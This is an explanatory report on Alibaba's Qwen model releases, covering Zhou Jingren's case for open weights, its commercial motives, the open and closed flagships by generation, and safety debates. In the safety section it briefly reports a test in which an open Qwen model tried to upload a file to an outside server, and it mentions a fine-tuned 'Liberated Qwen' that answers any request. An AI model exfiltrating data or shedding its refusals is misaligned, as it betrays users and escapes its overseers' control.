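Very little of this can be due to Qwen-72B. Hugging Face's download figure covers only 2026, more than two years after that model came out, and Alibaba had released several better generations by then. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads only in the summer of 2025. The derivatives are also fairly recent. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that developers added 180 to 210 of them a day in the first seven months of 2026. That is about 40,000, or roughly a quarter of all those on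 the site.

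## Why did Zhou favour open models of every size, and has Alibaba kept to it?

Zhou's public case for open models changed little between 2023 and 2026. He argued that very few companies can afford to train a large model, so if one of them gives its models away, many more people can use AI and adapt it to their own work. He also said that a range of sizes suits users with different budgets. Alibaba has openly released small and medium-sized models in most generations since Qwen-72B, but it has usually kept its most powerful model closed. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, which it released openly in August 2026, and that model's successor, Qwen4-Max, is closed.

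### Zhou's reasons

At the press conference for Qwen-72B in December 2023, Zhou called an open-source ecosystem "critical" to the development of language models and the applications built on them. In the longer version of the statement on the trade site EC MEA, he also promised that Alibaba would "continue to share our cutting-edge technology".

Zhou was more specific in Alizila's *Q&A*, an interview from late 2023. He said Alibaba had opened its 7-billion-parameter model for start-ups and smaller firms that wanted a cheaper way to develop AI. Developers could fine-tune a model from ModelScope and run it on Alibaba Cloud, another company's cloud or their own machines. A few thousand of a company's own examples may be enough to fine-tune a model for a customer-service assistant.

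By June 2025 Zhou had added the argument that open models relieve companies of the fear of being tied to one vendor, which he made at ModelScope's first developer conference, according to 宋 (2025), in *阿里云CTO周靖人：开源开放是模型生态发展的核心驱动力*. The owner of a closed model can raise its price or withdraw it after a company has built a product on it, but a company that has downloaded an open model's weights can keep using them. Zhou also argued that openness helps the model's developer, because more users send more feedback. Cao reported that Lin Junyang had made the same point in 2024, writing that "the community has also given us a lot of feedback".

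Zhou gave his fullest explanation on Chinese state television in January 2026, in a programme available in unofficial English transcript as Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. He said that training a leading model takes so much computing power that a handful of tech giants could end up with the most advanced technology, and that something as important as AI "shouldn't be owned by only a few players". He also said that open models let companies experiment more cheaply and give China a chance to help set technical standards instead of just following them.

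Alibaba is itself one of those few players. Publishing Qwen's weights lets many people use and modify the models, but they still depend on Alibaba for the next version because they don't have the training data or computing power to make it. Zhou's remedy therefore spreads the ability to use AI much more than the ability to create it.

Some other guests gave examples that support his point about adaptation. Wang Qian, who runs a robotics company, said it could not do "secondary development" on a closed model or integrate one deeply with its own. Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot-vacuum maker Ecovacs, valued being able to run Qwen on the company's own machines. Wang Qingbang's education company had combined its own models with Alibaba's open ones to grade about 600,000 school essays a day. But all the guests were Alibaba executives or customers, so viewers heard from nobody who had tried Qwen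 and chosen something else.

### How free models help sell cloud computing

Zhou said on television that once people have the models, "their use is tightly linked to cloud computing". This was the closest he came in these talks to saying that Alibaba gives models away to sell cloud services. On the same programme, Zhang Liang, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, described a platform where customers can rent computing power and run open models on it.

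Besides the customers who pay to use Qwen through the API, many large companies install the open models themselves on Alibaba Cloud, according to *阿里云AI大模型“狂飙* (李, 2025). Alibaba can therefore earn money from models that are free to download.

Lin was more direct about the motive. He wrote in 2024 that open-source development had "helped promote the commercialisation" of Alibaba's models because the developers using them were mainly "the core engineers at our potential customers". An engineer who has worked for months with a free Qwen model is likely to recommend Alibaba when their employer needs something bigger. Qian, who praised Qwen for being open, may be an example. He also said that Ecovacs had spent about 1 million yuan on calls to large models in three months and might spend 10 million in 2026, but he didn't say how much of this went to Alibaba.

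It is reasonable to infer from what Zhou's colleagues said and how Alibaba makes its money that free models are partly a way of finding customers. But Zhou openly told developers that they could run the models on rival clouds, and Alibaba earns nothing directly when they do.

### What "full-size" means

Alibaba uses "full-size" (全尺寸) to describe publishing models from small to large. In July 2025, Ye Jieping, another vice-president, said that Qwen had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing", according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). A modality is a type of data, such as text, images or sound. Alibaba had launched Qwen2.5-Max six months earlier without releasing its weights, so "full-scale" cannot have meant that every model was open.

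In an article two months later, Li used the Chinese phrase for "full-size" to describe a range from half a billion to a trillion parameters. The trillion-parameter model, Qwen3-Max, was closed, so the phrase covered everything Alibaba offered, whether or not people could download it.

Neither source attributes the phrase to Zhou. In its 2023 English announcement, Alibaba wrote only of "various sizes". Zhou came closest in January 2026, when he said Alibaba's goal was to offer "a full family of models" in different sizes, so that companies could choose the right balance of capability and cost. He, too, was talking about Alibaba's whole range. He also stressed the importance of open-sourcing models, but did not promise to open all of them.

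### What Alibaba opened and what it kept closed

The table compares the largest open model in six generations with the best closed model Alibaba was offering at about the same time.

| Generation | Largest open model | Licence of that model | Closed flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (June 2024) | 72 billion parameters | Alibaba's own | Tongyi Qianwen 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | 72 billion | Alibaba's own | Qwen-Max, then Qwen2.5-Max |
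| Qwen3 (April 2025) | 235 billion | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-Max (1 trillion) |
| Qwen3.7 (May 2026) | None | – | Qwen3.7-Max |
| Qwen3.8 (August 2026) | 2.4 trillion, text only | Alibaba's own, with revenue conditions | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max, which also accepts images and video |
| Qwen4 (November 2026) | None at launch | – | Qwen4-Max (2.4 trillion) |

Alibaba's open models were strong in 2024. Qwen2-72B ranked 6th of the 59 models Epoch AI was tracking at its release. Qwen2.5 followed with more than 100 downloadable models, counting quantised copies and versions for code and mathematics. On the same day, Alibaba unveiled an upgraded Qwen-Max, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Qwen2.5, Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Enhancements at 2024 Apsara Conference* (2024). At the conference, Zhou said the initiative would "empower developers and corporations of all sizes". Most Qwen2.5 models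 had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the 3-billion and 72-billion versions required special arrangements for commercial use, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *More, Better Open Source Options*.

With Qwen3, Alibaba put all the open models under Apache 2.0, without the restrictions of the 2023 licence. The closed Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, was about four times the size of the largest open model, but the extra size seems to have helped little. Qwen3-Max scored just behind that open model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*.

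The difference mattered more in 2026. In February and April, Alibaba released open Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models alongside closed "Plus" versions. The Qwen3.7 models, launched in May and June, were all closed. Meanwhile, other Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI and Z.ai, took turns producing the best open model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest yet when it came out in July. A few days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and said it would publish the weights.

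Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max as an open model in August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the release as a strategic shift for Alibaba and dates the closed Max line from January 2025, though Alibaba already had a closed model called Max in 2024. The timing suggests that competition from Moonshot was a major reason for the decision. Qwen3.8-Max placed fifth on the Artificial Analysis index, with 58 points against 60 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

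Unlike the hosted version, the downloadable version lacked image and video input and could not process a million tokens at once. Under the licence, companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to credit Qwen. Companies that sold access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, needed a separate licence once their revenue passed $50 million a year. This rule applied to the firms most likely to compete with Alibaba's cloud, which fits the idea that Alibaba expects to earn its money from hosting.

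Few people could have run the 2.4-trillion-parameter model anyway. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 1,200 GB, enough to fill fifteen 80 GB processors, whereas a quantised Qwen-72B fits on one. Qwen3.8-27B was more useful to most developers. It came out the same month with its image input intact and an Apache 2.0 licence, and it could run on a good laptop. It scored 52 on the index, compared with 47 for Qwen3.7-Max, the closed flagship of three months earlier, so anyone who could wait a few months got a higher-scoring model for free.

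Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that Alibaba launched the model on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights closed. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as the model Alibaba opened in August, so size alone cannot explain the change. Customers can use it only through Alibaba's API and apps. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) notes that the launch post mentions plans for smaller Qwen4 models but no plan to release the flagship's weights. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* also reports that small and medium-sized versions will follow. Neither Stan nor PyTorchKR gives a reason for keeping the flagship closed.

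### The dispute with Baidu

Not everyone in China thought giving models away made sense. In 2024 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said Baidu would not open its Ernie model because doing so was not cost-effective. He also thought there were already too many open models. The worry about cost was reasonable, because a company that spends heavily on training a model and then publishes it has to recover the money some other way, while competitors can use the model for nothing.

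Lin replied that open models bring in paying customers, and Baidu later came round to a similar view. According to a notice printed on the same newspaper page as 宋's article, Baidu released ten Ernie 4.5 models under Apache 2.0 in mid-2025 and also offered them through its own cloud.

Open models can compete with closed ones on quality. By August 2026, two of the top five models on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, were open, and both scored higher than Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. Li's point about money has held up better. Alibaba opened the smaller Qwen4 models but not the largest, which suggests it still thinks it can earn more from its best model by keeping it closed.

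### Weights that nobody can recall

A more serious objection concerns safety. A company that finds a fault in a closed model can correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once, but it cannot do this with published weights because other people already have copies. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Abacus AI, the start-up behind Smaug-72B, released a version called Liberated Qwen that answers any request.

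People in China also debate the value and risks of open models. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report, describes the debate as increasingly fierce and proposes steps towards "responsible open-source AI".

One reply is that outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly than a closed one. In October 2026, according to Stan, the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Users who run the model themselves can block such uploads by cutting it off from the internet. But finding a fault does not remove it from copies already in use.

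Another reply is that an open model does limited harm if it is much weaker than the best ones. This was fairly convincing for Qwen-72B, which scored well below GPT-4, but it is much less so for Qwen3.8-Max, which came close to the strongest models of its time.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Alibaba said that for Qwen4-Max it had removed data meant to improve a model's skill at cyberattacks, while keeping data on finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Removing data is more promising for open models, since it is usually easier to undo a model's refusals than to teach it a skill it never learned. Alibaba announced these measures for a closed model, but they would matter more for the smaller Qwen4 models it plans to release.

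In his June 2025 speech, Zhou said that openness makes models "more secure and trustworthy". The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "secure" or "safe", and he used it in a sentence about companies' fear of depending on one vendor. He didn't mention misuse in the speech as 宋 reported it. Nobody asked him about it in the 2023 interview or the television programme, and he didn't raise it himself, so his views on misuse are unknown.

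### Zhou's changing role in 2026

Zhou was no longer running Qwen when Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max or when it closed Qwen4-Max. His job had changed several times that year. According to *传阿里首席科学家周靖人将离职* (杨, 2026), he took direct charge of Qwen in early March after Lin Junyang left over plans to split up the model team. That account deserves some caution because the article mainly reported a rumour that Zhou had resigned, which Alibaba denied the next day.

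*阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职？* (林, 2026) reports that on 8 April Alibaba turned Tongyi Laboratory, which had developed Qwen, into a business unit headed by Zhou. He also became the group's chief AI architect and gave up his post as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. On 8 June the company merged the new unit with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, directly under Eddie Wu. Zhou became the group's chief scientist, with the task of setting up an institute for long-term AI research.

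Chief scientist is the highest academic title in Alibaba's technical ranks, and an unnamed source quoted by 林 described the appointment as recognition of Zhou's work. The new post also took him away from managing Qwen day to day. Within a week, the resignation rumour began to spread. On 14 June Alibaba told 林's newspaper that the rumour was entirely false and that people had been organising to spread it.

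Liu Dayiheng, a senior researcher, now leads Qwen, according to two employees cited in Osawa's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Liu presented Qwen's download figures at the Apsara Conference in September 2026, three years after Zhou promised the 72-billion-parameter model there. Alibaba's press release for the 2026 event quotes Joe Tsai and Eddie Wu on the company's strategy. Alibaba also announced at the conference that the Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 series would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026).
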